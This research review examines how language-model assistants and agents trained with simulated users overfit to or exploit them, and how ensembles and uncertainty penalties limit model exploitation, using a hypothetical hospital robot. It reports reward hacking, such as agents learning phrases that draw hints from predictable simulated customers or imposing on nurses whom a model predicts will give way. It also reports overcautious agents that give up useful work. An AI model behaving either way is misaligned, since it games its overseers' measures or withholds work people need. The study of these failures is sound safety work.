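Language-model assistants can overfit badly to simulated users. Training one assistant with a role-playing model raised its score with that model by 20 points out of 100, but people liked it no better than the untrained version. Training with a simulated user fine-tuned on real messages produced an assistant that people did prefer. Most of the evidence shows that what an assistant learns with one simulator transfers poorly to others, which can happen without exploitation. An experiment with an unusually predictable simulator comes closer to showing exploitation. As in the *Overcooked* studies, none of these assistants had an impact penalty.

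### One assistant, four simulated users

Suh and colleagues trained copies of the same small language model, each with a different simulated user. They kept the training method and the judges that graded the conversations the same, so any difference between the trained assistants comes from the simulated users.

Each simulated user received a goal taken from a real conversation, such as making a text more concise. The assistant didn't see the goal and had to work it out from the messages. After at most five exchanges, two language models graded the conversation from 0 to 10, and the assistant learned to raise the average grade. The four simulated users were:

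- a basic role-player, which was a language model with instructions to act as a human user and avoid too much detail
- a role-player whose first message came from a real person
- a role-player with a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user
- a simulator fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. At each turn, participants saw responses from two assistants side by side and chose one to continue the conversation. They made at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants.

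| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training an assistant with the basic role-player brought no detectable benefit. Participants often found that assistant thorough but stiff, and said it used too many bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more aware of context, though some found its answers too long when they wanted something brief. It had a real but modest advantage over the untrained assistant, which participants still chose about two times in five.

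The human study included only the basic role-player. Suh and colleagues compared all four simulators using WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes the next response in each conversation, and other language models check it against a list of requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1 percent of the requirements. Training raised this to 53.6 percent with the basic role-player, 56.6 with the real first message, 57.7 with personas and 61.5 with the fine-tuned simulator.

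Simpler improvements to a role-player closed about half of the gap. A realistic first message seems to account for much of that improvement, and the fine-tuned simulator's conversations also started from real messages. WildBench may somewhat favor the fine-tuned simulator because both use conversations from WildChat, although Suh and colleagues kept WildBench's conversations out of training. The human study doesn't have this problem.

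The advantage also depended on the task. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the basic role-player, but the two did not differ significantly in math or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that a story has to suit the person who asked for it, while a problem with a correct answer mostly tests whether the assistant can solve it.

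### Changing the partner

Suh and colleagues also paired each trained assistant with simulated users it hadn't trained with. One was the second fine-tuned simulator, which was built from later conversations and wasn't used to train any assistant. The table gives the judges' grades on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
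|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 88.5 with that role-player but only 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. Some of this drop comes from the fine-tuned simulator being harder to satisfy, not from overfitting. Even the untrained assistant scored 7.6 points lower with it. Each assistant's gain over the untrained one is therefore a fairer measure. Training with the basic role-player raised scores by 20.0 points with that role-player but only 12.0 with the fine-tuned simulator, so two fifths of the gain did not carry over. Training with the fine-tuned simulator raised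 scores by 20 to 25 points with every partner.

How well an assistant appears to generalize depends heavily on which role-player it is tested with. The assistant trained with the basic role-player kept 19.6 of its 20.0 points when tested with the role-player that opened with a real message. A developer who ran only that test would have concluded that the assistant generalized almost perfectly.

With the fine-tuned simulator as the partner, the difference also grew as conversations got longer. Grades fell for both the assistant trained with it and one trained with a role-player, but they fell faster for the latter. With the role-player as the partner, the gap stayed about the same. This fits the argument that a simulator's errors compound over a conversation.

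Suh and colleagues hoped that switching an assistant to a new partner would show whether it had really improved or was exploiting a simulator's quirks. The switch can reveal a problem, but as in *Overcooked*, a lower score may only mean that the assistant was poorly prepared for the new partner.

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored at least as well with every role-player as the assistant trained with that role-player. This weakens the case for exploitation, because an assistant that had learned tricks specific to its own role-player might be expected to outscore other assistants with it. It does not rule exploitation out, because two assistants can get the same score in different ways.

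The judges are another possible source of error. With the second fine-tuned simulator, training with the basic role-player still raised scores by 11.9 points, although people saw no improvement. The human study covered only writing tasks and compared single responses, which may explain the difference. But the same two judges also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to get high scores from them. An error in the grading would look the same in these scores as an error in the human model.

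### Do bigger models make better simulated users?

To test whether more capable language models play people more convincingly, Suh and colleagues ran the persona role-player on newer models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters instead of the older 14-billion-parameter one. The resulting assistants met 57.5 and 59.2 percent of the WildBench requirements, compared with 57.7 percent with the older model, and neither was significantly better than the original assistant in direct comparisons.

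Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants. Assistants trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 percent of the requirements, respectively. The assistant trained with the largest simulator beat the one trained with the medium-sized simulator in 56.8 percent of comparisons. The larger simulators were also better at predicting real messages they hadn't seen. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but not more like a user, while a larger fine-tuned model captures more of the variety in its data. They didn't test these assistants with people.

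This suggests that a hospital that needs a model of its nurses would still need recordings of them, even if it bought a more capable general model. But the assistants in the experiment had only 3 billion parameters, and a much stronger assistant might learn different things from the same simulated users.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

The differences between role-players and people are measurable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, people played airline and retail customers, following the same instructions as the simulated users and dealing with the same customer-service agent. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, differed from them as follows:

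| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while real ones often began with only a vague request. Real customers were more likely to use accusing language, such as calling a situation ridiculous. The researchers counted these behaviors by matching words and phrases, so they can't say how often customers were responding to a mistake by the agent.

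The simulated customers' cooperation made the agent look better than it was. It completed 63.6 percent of its tasks with people but up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. The simulators also rated the conversations generously afterwards. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55 percent of the rating scale, although it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

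No agent was trained with these simulators, so the study measures errors in the human models but not whether agents exploit them. An agent could exploit these errors, though, because most simulated customers would resist less than real ones if it asked for too much information or carried on after a mistake.

Fine-tuning on human text didn't solve the problem in this study. All four models specialized in imitating people matched real customers less well than the best general models did. One was UserLM-8B, whose approach Suh and colleagues followed when they fine-tuned their own simulator on WildChat. When playing a customer, UserLM-8B gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers per message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Agents succeeded less often with the specialized models than with people, but the researchers attributed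 this to the models' difficulty in following detailed instructions.

The two results are compatible. WildChat shows how people talk to a general chatbot, and a simulator trained on it helped an assistant with that kind of conversation. But WildChat contains little about how a customer deals with an airline over a particular booking and complaint.

Better instructions may not be enough to make simulated users behave like real ones either. The researchers gave one simulator a persona based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall score for similarity to human users fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

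### When training lowers the score

In the experiments by Suh and colleagues, training with a poor simulator wasted effort but did little measurable harm. Wang and colleagues report a case in which such training made an assistant worse. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks. In one, the assistant helped a user revise a document and was scored on the overlap between the final text and a reference version, using a standard metric called BLEU. In the other, it helped a student solve a difficult math problem and was scored on whether the final answer was correct.

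| Training | Document editing (BLEU) | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed, recorded conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

The uncalibrated simulator was a language model that had only been instructed to play a user. The assistant trained with it scored well below the untrained assistant on editing and wrote about 60 percent more text, but its math accuracy rose. As with the math and coding results in WildBench, an unrealistic user seems to do less harm on tasks that have a correct answer.

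Wang and colleagues then calibrated the simulator by fine-tuning it on recorded conversations, and the editing score recovered. No people took part in the test. A much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user both in the test and in the conversations used for calibration. The calibrated simulator had therefore learned to imitate the test user, though they present calibration as bringing it closer to human behavior. The fixed conversations also came from Qwen3-235B. Of the three trained assistants in the table, only the one whose training included nothing from the test user did badly at editing.

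The result is still a useful example of overfitting, because switching from one language model to another was enough to turn training from a benefit into a loss. But it can't show that calibration brings an assistant closer to real people. For editing, calibration beat fixed conversations by only 0.8 points, less than the variation between runs.

Wang and colleagues argue that the assistant learned to exploit the uncalibrated simulator. They found that such simulators tend to accept wrong answers or give away the correct one too early. The reward depended on the final document or answer, not on the simulator's approval, so the assistant more likely benefited because the simulator had the reference text in its instructions and revealed parts of it. An assistant that learned to wait for these hints, or to encourage them, would do well in training and poorly with a user who revealed less. This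 explanation fits, but the main results include only scores with the test user, so they don't show whether the assistant was doing better with the uncalibrated simulator at the same time.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) comes closer to evidence of exploitation. It trained agents on customer-service tasks with a language model as the customer, and compared two versions of the customer that differed only in temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. The customer's wording varied at a temperature of 1.0 but was nearly the same each time at 0.1.

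The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards during training and reached them sooner. But its performance on a separate benchmark got worse, while that of the agent trained with the more varied customer did not. The paper calls this user-simulator hacking, and suggests that agents learn phrases that draw extra hints or favorable replies from a predictable customer. The reward again depended on whether the company's database ended up in the correct state, so the agent couldn't earn it by flattering the customer.

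An agent that exploits its simulated customer should earn high training rewards and do worse elsewhere, but this pattern could have other causes. A predictable customer may be easier to serve, and an agent trained on only one way of phrasing requests may fail to understand others. Settling the question would require finding the phrases that produced the hints and showing that they stop working with other customers. The benchmark also used a language model as the customer, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would perform with people.

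### Training with more difficult users

If cooperative simulators are the problem, one remedy is to make them less cooperative. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes persona instructions for simulated customers, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one question at a time. A language model repeatedly rewrote the program, keeping versions whose customers behaved more like those in 495 real conversations from the study of airline and retail customers. In a blind test, people judged the improved customers to be human 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 46.5 percent for the ordinary simulator. They judged real people to be human almost exactly as often as the improved customers.

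The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of an agent on equal amounts of data from successful conversations. One copy learned only from conversations with ordinary simulated customers, and the other from a mixture that included the new personas. Thirty-six people tried the agents in 239 chats without knowing which one they had, and cards on the screen suggested what they might say next.

The agent trained with the personas completed 36.4 percent of its tasks, compared with 29.5 percent for the other agent. People reported unwanted actions in 10.2 percent of its chats, compared with 18.6 percent of the other agent's. With roughly 120 chats per agent, the difference in task success could easily be due to chance. The difference in unwanted actions is somewhat stronger evidence, but not conclusive.

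An agent that had practiced only with agreeable simulated customers seems to have taken more actions that real customers didn't want, which is the result most relevant to side effects. Exploitation is an unlikely cause, because the agent learned by copying successful conversations, not by searching for whatever earned the highest reward. It had probably seen too few customers who objected or left something unclear.

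In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator specifically for this purpose on human conversations, including some in which users had explained what they were thinking. They also trained it to show 13 kinds of awkward behavior, such as gradually changing its demands or refusing to clarify them. They then trained agents on the same tasks with either this simulator or GPT-5.5 playing the user, and tested the agents with nine other simulated users.

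The agent trained with the new simulator scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. One of the nine was GPT-5.6, a close relative of GPT-5.5. If the agent trained with GPT-5.5 had learned to exploit that family of models, it should have done relatively well with GPT-5.6, but it trailed there by more than average. This result, too, looks more like poor preparation for varied users than successful exploitation. Phan and colleagues tested the trained agents only with simulators, so the comparison doesn't show how either agent would do with people.

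The same paper found that GPT-5.5, acting as the agent, completed 82 to 84 percent of customer-service tasks when leading general models played the customers. It gives 63.6 percent for real users, the same figure *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reported for an older agent. If the human data came from that study, the better agent could explain part of the difference.

A simulator trained to seem realistic can exploit errors in its reward, just as an agent can. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) tried several rewards for natural-sounding messages, and some of them made the simulators easier to tell from real users than simulators trained without such a reward. The simulators had learned to satisfy a flawed measure of naturalness. The paper had success with a classifier that kept learning to separate simulated from real conversations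 as the simulator changed. A human model may therefore score well on a fixed test of realism by exploiting the test's errors.

The simulated user can also supply the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained simulators to assess each response from the user's point of view and used those assessments to train small assistants. These assistants met more of the WildBench requirements than assistants trained on a separate judge's grades. An inaccurate simulator could still reward flattery or evasion, but relying on a human model for the reward isn't always a mistake, at least for small assistants and when the model has learned to be critical.

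### An agreeable person in the baseline

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a simulated user as one kind of world model, which predicts what would happen if an agent took a given action in a given situation. An impact rollout makes the same kind of prediction. If an impact penalty uses a simulator that is too cooperative, its rollout of the agent's plan will be wrong whenever real people would have resisted.

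Suppose a hospital uses an assistant to arrange nurses' shifts, and the assistant's impact is the extra minutes staff spend on the schedule. One day, the assistant swaps eight shifts without asking anyone. Without the assistant, staff would have spent 20 minutes on the schedule that day. Real nurses would contest six of the swaps, at ten minutes each, so the total would be 80 minutes and the true impact 60. An agreeable human model predicts they will contest only one, which gives a total of 30 minutes and a measured impact of 10.

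The assistant could instead ask all eight nurses first, which would take two minutes each and avoid the arguments. The model predicts this correctly, so the measured impact is 16 minutes. The penalty therefore favors swapping the shifts without asking the nurses, even though that takes nearly four times as much of their time. An assistant that optimized its reward would learn to impose on people in ways the model predicts they will accept.

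The direction of the error depends on what the penalty counts. It could instead count the shifts that were still different at the end of the day. The real nurses would have reversed six of the eight swaps, leaving two, but the agreeable model would predict that seven remained, so the assistant's impact would look too large. Agreeable models underestimate the work and annoyance that an agent causes, but they can overestimate how long its changes last. An assistant under this second penalty would gain nothing from the nurses' supposed patience.

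Researchers have paid much less attention to predicting what people would do if the agent took no action. WildChat contains only conversations in which an assistant replied, so it can't show what a person would have written, looked up or given up on without one. The simulators in these studies also learn only to answer an agent's messages. In the recommender experiment by Carroll and colleagues, most of the error came from the baseline, even though that model had recordings of feeds close to the baseline. A hospital could fine-tune an accurate simulator of how nurses respond to its assistant and still not know how they would have arranged the shifts themselves.

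Recalculating the impact with a proxy human could expose some of these errors. The results from Suh and colleagues suggest building the proxy from different data, preferably real behavior, because testing with another role-playing model would have revealed almost none of the problem. For the shift assistant, two language models that both predict nurses will give way would both estimate the impact of swapping the shifts at ten minutes.

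## Do ensembles and uncertainty penalties prevent the exploitation?

Ensembles and uncertainty penalties only partly prevent the exploitation. An uncertainty penalty lowers the agent's reward for entering situations where the model's prediction may be wrong. It would protect against a human model's errors if designers knew how large those errors could be. They usually have to estimate this from the disagreement among several models, called an ensemble, but models that learned from similar data tend to make the same mistakes. A penalized agent may also refuse useful work in unfamiliar situations, and some versions of the penalty reward it for making people easier to predict. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots. The studies that used data from people tested predictions of their ratings or survey answers, not of what they would do around an agent.

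### A guarantee for cautious estimates

Suppose the human model predicts an impact of d̂(π) for plan π, whose true impact is d(π). The designers add a margin u(π) for the prediction's possible error, so the agent pays λ(d̂ + u) instead of λd̂. If R(π) is the plan's reward, its true score is J(π) = R(π) − λd(π). The agent picks the plan π̂ with the highest cautious score, R − λ(d̂ + u). If the margin covers the error for every plan, so that |d − d̂| ≤ u, then for any other plan π:

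J(π̂) ≥ R(π̂) − λ(d̂(π̂) + u(π̂))

≥ R(π) − λ(d̂(π) + u(π))

≥ R(π) − λ(d(π) + 2u(π))

= J(π) − 2λu(π)

The first line holds because the chosen plan's true impact can't exceed its cautious estimate. The second holds because the agent chose the plan with the highest cautious score. The third holds because the model overestimates the other plan's impact by at most u(π).

In the earlier example, plans A and B had rewards of 10 and 6, and the model predicted an impact of 2 for plan A when the true impact was 8. A valid margin for plan A is therefore at least 6, which lowers its cautious score to 2 or less. If the margin for plan B is 0, the robot chooses B and gets its true score of 5. The guarantee also means the robot can't do worse than staying idle, as long as the penalty compares two rollouts. An idle robot's two rollouts are identical, so its impact is 0 and needs no margin.

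This form of argument comes from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, a method for training an agent entirely from recorded data. Their theorem reads:

η_M(π̂) ≥ sup_π { η_M(π) − 2λε_u(π) }

Here η_M(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns in the real environment, and ε_u(π) is the discounted sum of the margins along its simulated path. The margin bounds the error in predicting the next state, and λ converts that error into lost reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the most widely applicable version sets λ to 99, because one wrong prediction can affect everything that follows. The impact version doesn't need this conversion, since u already covers the plan's whole impact. But u has to cover the errors in both rollouts, e(a) − e(∅), including the error in predicting an idle hour that never took place.

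The guarantee requires a margin that is large enough for every plan the agent might choose. Yu and colleagues assume that such a margin is available, but acknowledge that the estimate they use in practice "lacks theoretical guarantees". A margin that covers the error for 95 percent of plans still fails for about 50 plans in 1,000, and the agent will tend to pick one for which it fails in the agent's favor. The agent is now optimizing against d̂ + u instead of d̂, so it can still exploit the model wherever u is too small.

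### Five models instead of one

The usual way to estimate u is with an ensemble, which is several models trained to make the same prediction. Each model starts from different random settings or learns from a different sample of the recordings. Their predictions should be similar where there is plenty of data, but little keeps them similar where there is none.

Suppose the hospital trains five models of its nurses. All five predict an impact of 1 for plan B, and the designers penalize the robot based on the highest prediction. The table shows two possible sets of predictions for plan A.

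| Predictions for plan A | Average | Worst case | Cautious score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1, 7, 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 | B |
| 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 | 2.2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | A |

In the first row, one model predicts an impact of 7, perhaps because it learned from a few recordings of blocked corridors, and this prediction is enough to change the robot's choice. If the robot had used the average of the five predictions, plan A would still have won with a score of 7. Adding one standard deviation to the average gives an impact of 5.1 and reduces plan A's score to 4.9, so plan B would have won by only 0.1. The robot makes the right choice although the guarantee's condition is not met, since the worst case is still below the true impact of 8.

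In the second row, none of the five models has data on blocked corridors. All five predict that the nurses will carry on as usual. Because they agree, the robot chooses plan A. Adding more models with the same gap in their data wouldn't change its choice.

### Errors that all the models share

Each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own, and disagreement between the models measures only the second part. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1, and the shared part accounts for 80 percent of the variance. The predictions then differ from one another with a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45. The average of five models still has an error with a standard deviation of √(0.8 + 0.2/5), or about 0.92, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.89. A designer who set the penalty at twice the disagreement would expect it to cover the error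 about 95 percent of the time, but it would do so only about 67 percent of the time.

This matters more when the robot searches through many plans. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally harmful plans, averaging five models with this much shared error reduces the understatement only from 3.2 to about 3.0. If the models disagree equally about every plan, penalizing disagreement doesn't change which of those plans the robot chooses, though it may lead the robot to stay idle.

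In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how much error six language models shared when they played survey respondents from 12 countries. The models answered 60 questions from two international surveys, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real respondents' answers. Fifty-eight percent of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six. The models came from four families, and the two largest were wrong about as often as the smaller ones.

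But an impact penalty depends on the difference between two predictions, and Zerhoudi found that differences were easier to check. About 65 percent of the shared error was the same in every country, so that part canceled when he compared two countries, just as an equal error in both rollouts cancels on the ward. He tested how well disagreement identified bad estimates by calculating how often a clearly wrong estimate showed more disagreement than a clearly acceptable one. The result was 71 percent for single countries and 87 percent for differences between countries, compared with 50 percent by chance.

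This is probably the most encouraging result for an impact penalty, though it has limits. A fifth of the original error variance was shared by all the models but differed between countries, so it didn't cancel when countries were compared or show up as disagreement between models. Errors about two countries may also cancel more easily than errors about a ward with and without a robot, since the models' training data covers both countries but may not cover the robot. Zerhoudi says one has to test whether a simulator's bias is similar enough across two systems, and notes that his study doesn't cover an agent that optimizes against the simulators.

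Data from people can reduce the shared error. Zerhoudi estimated the models' average error on each answer in seven countries, then subtracted it from their predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, while the disagreement among the models did not change. A group of hospitals could make a similar correction for the idle hour by recording what nurses do on wards without robots.

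### Optimizing against predicted ratings

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested a language model that optimized against an ensemble of reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. It compared several ways of combining their predictions. When the language model wrote many answers and kept the one with the highest score, scoring each answer by the lowest prediction or subtracting a penalty for disagreement prevented any decline in true quality. Scoring by the average did not always prevent a decline when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced the decline, but eliminating it also required a small penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one. The study measured true quality with a larger reward model rather than human ratings.

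In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on real human preferences and compared two types of five-member ensemble. In one, the members shared the same pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from general text, and differed only in their later training on preferences. In the other, each member had its own pretraining. They used a single reward model and each type of ensemble to pick the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with ordinary ones. The chosen summaries won 85.3 percent of comparisons with the single reward model, 87.3 percent with the ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90 percent with the ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

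During reinforcement learning, the training score sometimes kept rising while the score from the larger reward model fell. The *Overcooked* studies didn't measure this pattern of exploitation. It was most common with single reward models and rarest with the varied ensembles. A separate language model that hadn't seen the preference data detected more of it than the larger reward model did.

The ensembles still failed when all their members had learned the same error. About 8 percent of the answers in the human preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, the assistant used lists in roughly half of its answers. Its summaries doubled in length in one task. In another, where the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the assistant's answers had moved so far from the training data that all the reward models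 scored them wrongly in the same way. The reward models' scores did diverge more during training, particularly among models pretrained separately, but not on these features.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimizing the average of many reward models leads to the right policy if their errors have no common bias. If they share a bias, the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the biased average.

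A hospital that asked one language model to play five different nurses would probably get the weaker type of ensemble. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which the uncertainty of such an ensemble was only weakly related to its actual errors. They attributed this partly to the fact that all the members came from the same language model. But using separate models doesn't guarantee an improvement. In Zerhoudi's study, using only one model from each family made almost no difference to how well disagreement identified errors.

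### What the robot experiments measured

Yu and colleagues tested *MOPO* on simulated robots that learned to run or hop from recorded movements. *MOPO* scored higher than its unpenalized predecessor on 11 of 12 datasets. It averaged 36.7, compared with the predecessor's 23.5, on a scale where 0 is no better than random actions and 100 matches an expert.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), published at about the same time, used a stricter method. It trained four models and classed a situation as unknown if the largest difference between any two of their predictions exceeded a threshold. The simulated episode then stopped with a large loss. For the first set of predictions about plan A, the difference would be 6, so a threshold of 5 would rule the plan out. The method had the best results in 12 of 20 settings. Without this protection, the robots' real performance often began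 to fall after a few hundred rounds of training, which Kidambi and colleagues took as a sign that the robots were exploiting the model. With it, real performance kept improving, and the predicted score never rose far above the real one.

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found another explanation for these results, which look like good evidence that uncertainty penalties prevent model exploitation. They replaced the learned model with a perfect one, so every uncertainty penalty fell to zero. If model errors had been the only problem, the robots should have done at least as well as before.

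| Robot and recordings | Learned model with a penalty | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium quality | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Hopper, medium quality | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Walker, medium quality | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker, medium and expert quality | 115.2 | 7.7 |

The cause was that these methods simulate only a few steps at a time, to keep errors from building up, and then estimate how much reward will follow. Some states appear only at the last step of a simulation, so the agent never practices acting from them and never corrects its estimates of their value. It then heads for the states whose value it overestimates most. In a simple test world, correcting the estimates for 0.4 percent of states solved the problem.

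Uncertainty penalties incidentally hid this flaw, because states that appear only at the end of a simulation tend to be far from the recorded data, where the models also disagree. Sims and colleagues checked whether exploited model errors could explain the inflated values instead. That would have required predicted rewards of around 100 million, but the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones.

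The critique leaves open whether uncertainty penalties help against model errors. Sims and colleagues point out that the models in these benchmarks are very accurate, so there was little for an agent to exploit. Models of people are much less accurate, and a penalty could matter more there, but the benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well it would work. The simulated ward proposed earlier could show whether the penalty addresses errors in the human model, because one of its robots trains with the nurses' true rules. If that robot also failed without an uncertainty penalty, the penalty would be fixing something other than those errors.

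Uncertainty penalties have also worked outside simulation. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes real robots that trained with a penalty similar to the one in *MOPO*. But *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested the uncertainty estimates behind that penalty and found them far too small. The ensemble's members shared part of their network. Training them independently roughly halved the overconfidence, but the ensemble still underestimated its error 100 steps ahead by a factor of 5.2. A range that should have contained the true outcome 68 percent of the time contained it only 15 percent.

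A designer can correct a margin that is consistently too small by multiplying it. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* had some success with a separate multiplier for each prediction length, although mainly on the original ensemble. Finding the multiplier requires comparing predictions with real outcomes. A robot's makers can do this by letting it walk, but a hospital could at best compare averages for the idle hour.

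### When caution stops useful work

Suppose a new wing opens, and the robot has to take blood there for an urgent operation. The delivery has a reward of 10, and the models correctly predict an average impact of 1. But none of them has data from the new wing, and their predictions differ so much that the margin is 12. The cautious score is 10 − 1 − 12 = −3, so the robot stays in its dock and gives up a true score of 9. The guarantee still holds because it allows a loss of up to 2 × 12 = 24 compared with making the delivery.

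The robot collects no data on what it avoids, just as the robot car in the study by Swamy and colleagues collected none on the merge it never tried, so the models keep disagreeing. Long predictions make the problem worse because margins grow as the models' forecasts diverge. Under the initial inaction baseline, almost any plan late in a shift could look too risky.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between two slot machines. The recordings cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. An ensemble's uncertainty about the other machine is about ten times as large. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always plays the familiar machine, even if the other one pays out every time. Ni and colleagues instead train an agent to do well on average across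 the models in the ensemble. This agent tries the unfamiliar machine a few times and then stays with whichever pays better.

They extended this approach to the simulated robots and tested uncertainty penalties of different sizes. On the 12 main running and hopping tasks, the average score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with a small one and 57.4 with the largest. Some tasks still benefited a lot from a penalty, with one hopping robot's score rising from 54.2 to 105.8. Even without a penalty, the method relies on the ensemble's disagreement, because it ends a simulation once the models' uncertainty exceeds its maximum in the recorded data.

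The approach is also harder to apply to an impact penalty, because trying an unfamiliar route doesn't correct the robot's baseline, whereas the slot-machine agent learns from each payout it sees. A failed experiment on a ward can also harm someone.

Caution early in training may also cause problems later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on recorded data exploited their reward models more once they began learning from new attempts. The models were then optimizing the average score of an ensemble, and they quickly found answers that some of its members scored too highly. This seems to be a reason to keep penalizing disagreement when the agent starts to learn from experience, and to avoid too much caution beforehand.

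An uncertain system can ask someone instead of refusing. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) recommends a cautious imitator that does this. Zerhoudi's data give some idea of how much asking selectively might help. He supposed that researchers asked real people about the 20 percent of country comparisons on which the simulators disagreed most. Among the remaining comparisons that he could classify, the share with errors above ten percentage points fell from 63.7 to 54.8 percent. About half of the remaining comparisons were too uncertain to classify. A robot that asked a nurse about its most uncertain plans would therefore probably avoid some bad ones, but it could still be wrong about many of the others.

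### A reason to make people predictable

A prediction can be uncertain because the model lacks data or because people behave differently from one day to the next. An uncertainty penalty should apply only to the first kind of uncertainty, but the practical version of *MOPO* doesn't distinguish between them. Each of its models predicts an average outcome and a standard deviation, and the penalty is the largest of these standard deviations. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classifies this as a measure of randomness and notes that Yu and colleagues tried no other. This penalty may do little harm when the model predicts how a simulated robot's legs move, but it can give the agent a bad incentive when the model predicts what people do.

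Suppose a nurse takes the left corridor on 80 percent of her trips, where she has to move five drip stands to get through. On the other trips she takes the right corridor, which is clear. She moves four stands per trip on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the robot leaves her alone, its impact is 0, but a penalty of this type adds 2 for the uncertainty. If the robot parks across the right corridor, she always goes left and moves five stands. The robot's impact is then 1 and the uncertainty is 0, for a total of 1. The idle rollout is equally unpredictable in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The penalty gives the robot a reason to take away her choice of corridor, even though every prediction was correct.

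Some newer methods deliberately penalize human variability. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an action's score both when an ensemble's estimate of it is uncertain and when three simulated annotators disagree about its value. The second penalty is reasonable if the disagreement means the goal is unclear. But if applied to predictions of behavior, it would penalize the robot for differences between nurses' habits.

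In principle, an ensemble can separate the two kinds of uncertainty:

total variance = average of the members' own variances + variance of the members' average predictions

The first term represents randomness and the second represents ignorance. If five models have all learned the nurse's habits, each predicts an average of 4 stands with a variance of 4. The first term is then 4 and the second is 0, so a penalty on the second term alone gives the robot no reason to block the corridor. Suppose instead that four models assign probability 1 to her moving 5 stands and the fifth assigns probability 1 to her moving none. The average and total variance are still 4, but the first term is now 0 and the second is 4.

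Even a perfect separation would leave the robot some incentive to control people. If the models disagree about what nurses do in the new wing, the robot could reduce its uncertainty penalty by keeping the nurses out. Interfering would increase its impact penalty, but that increase might be smaller than the reduction in the uncertainty penalty.

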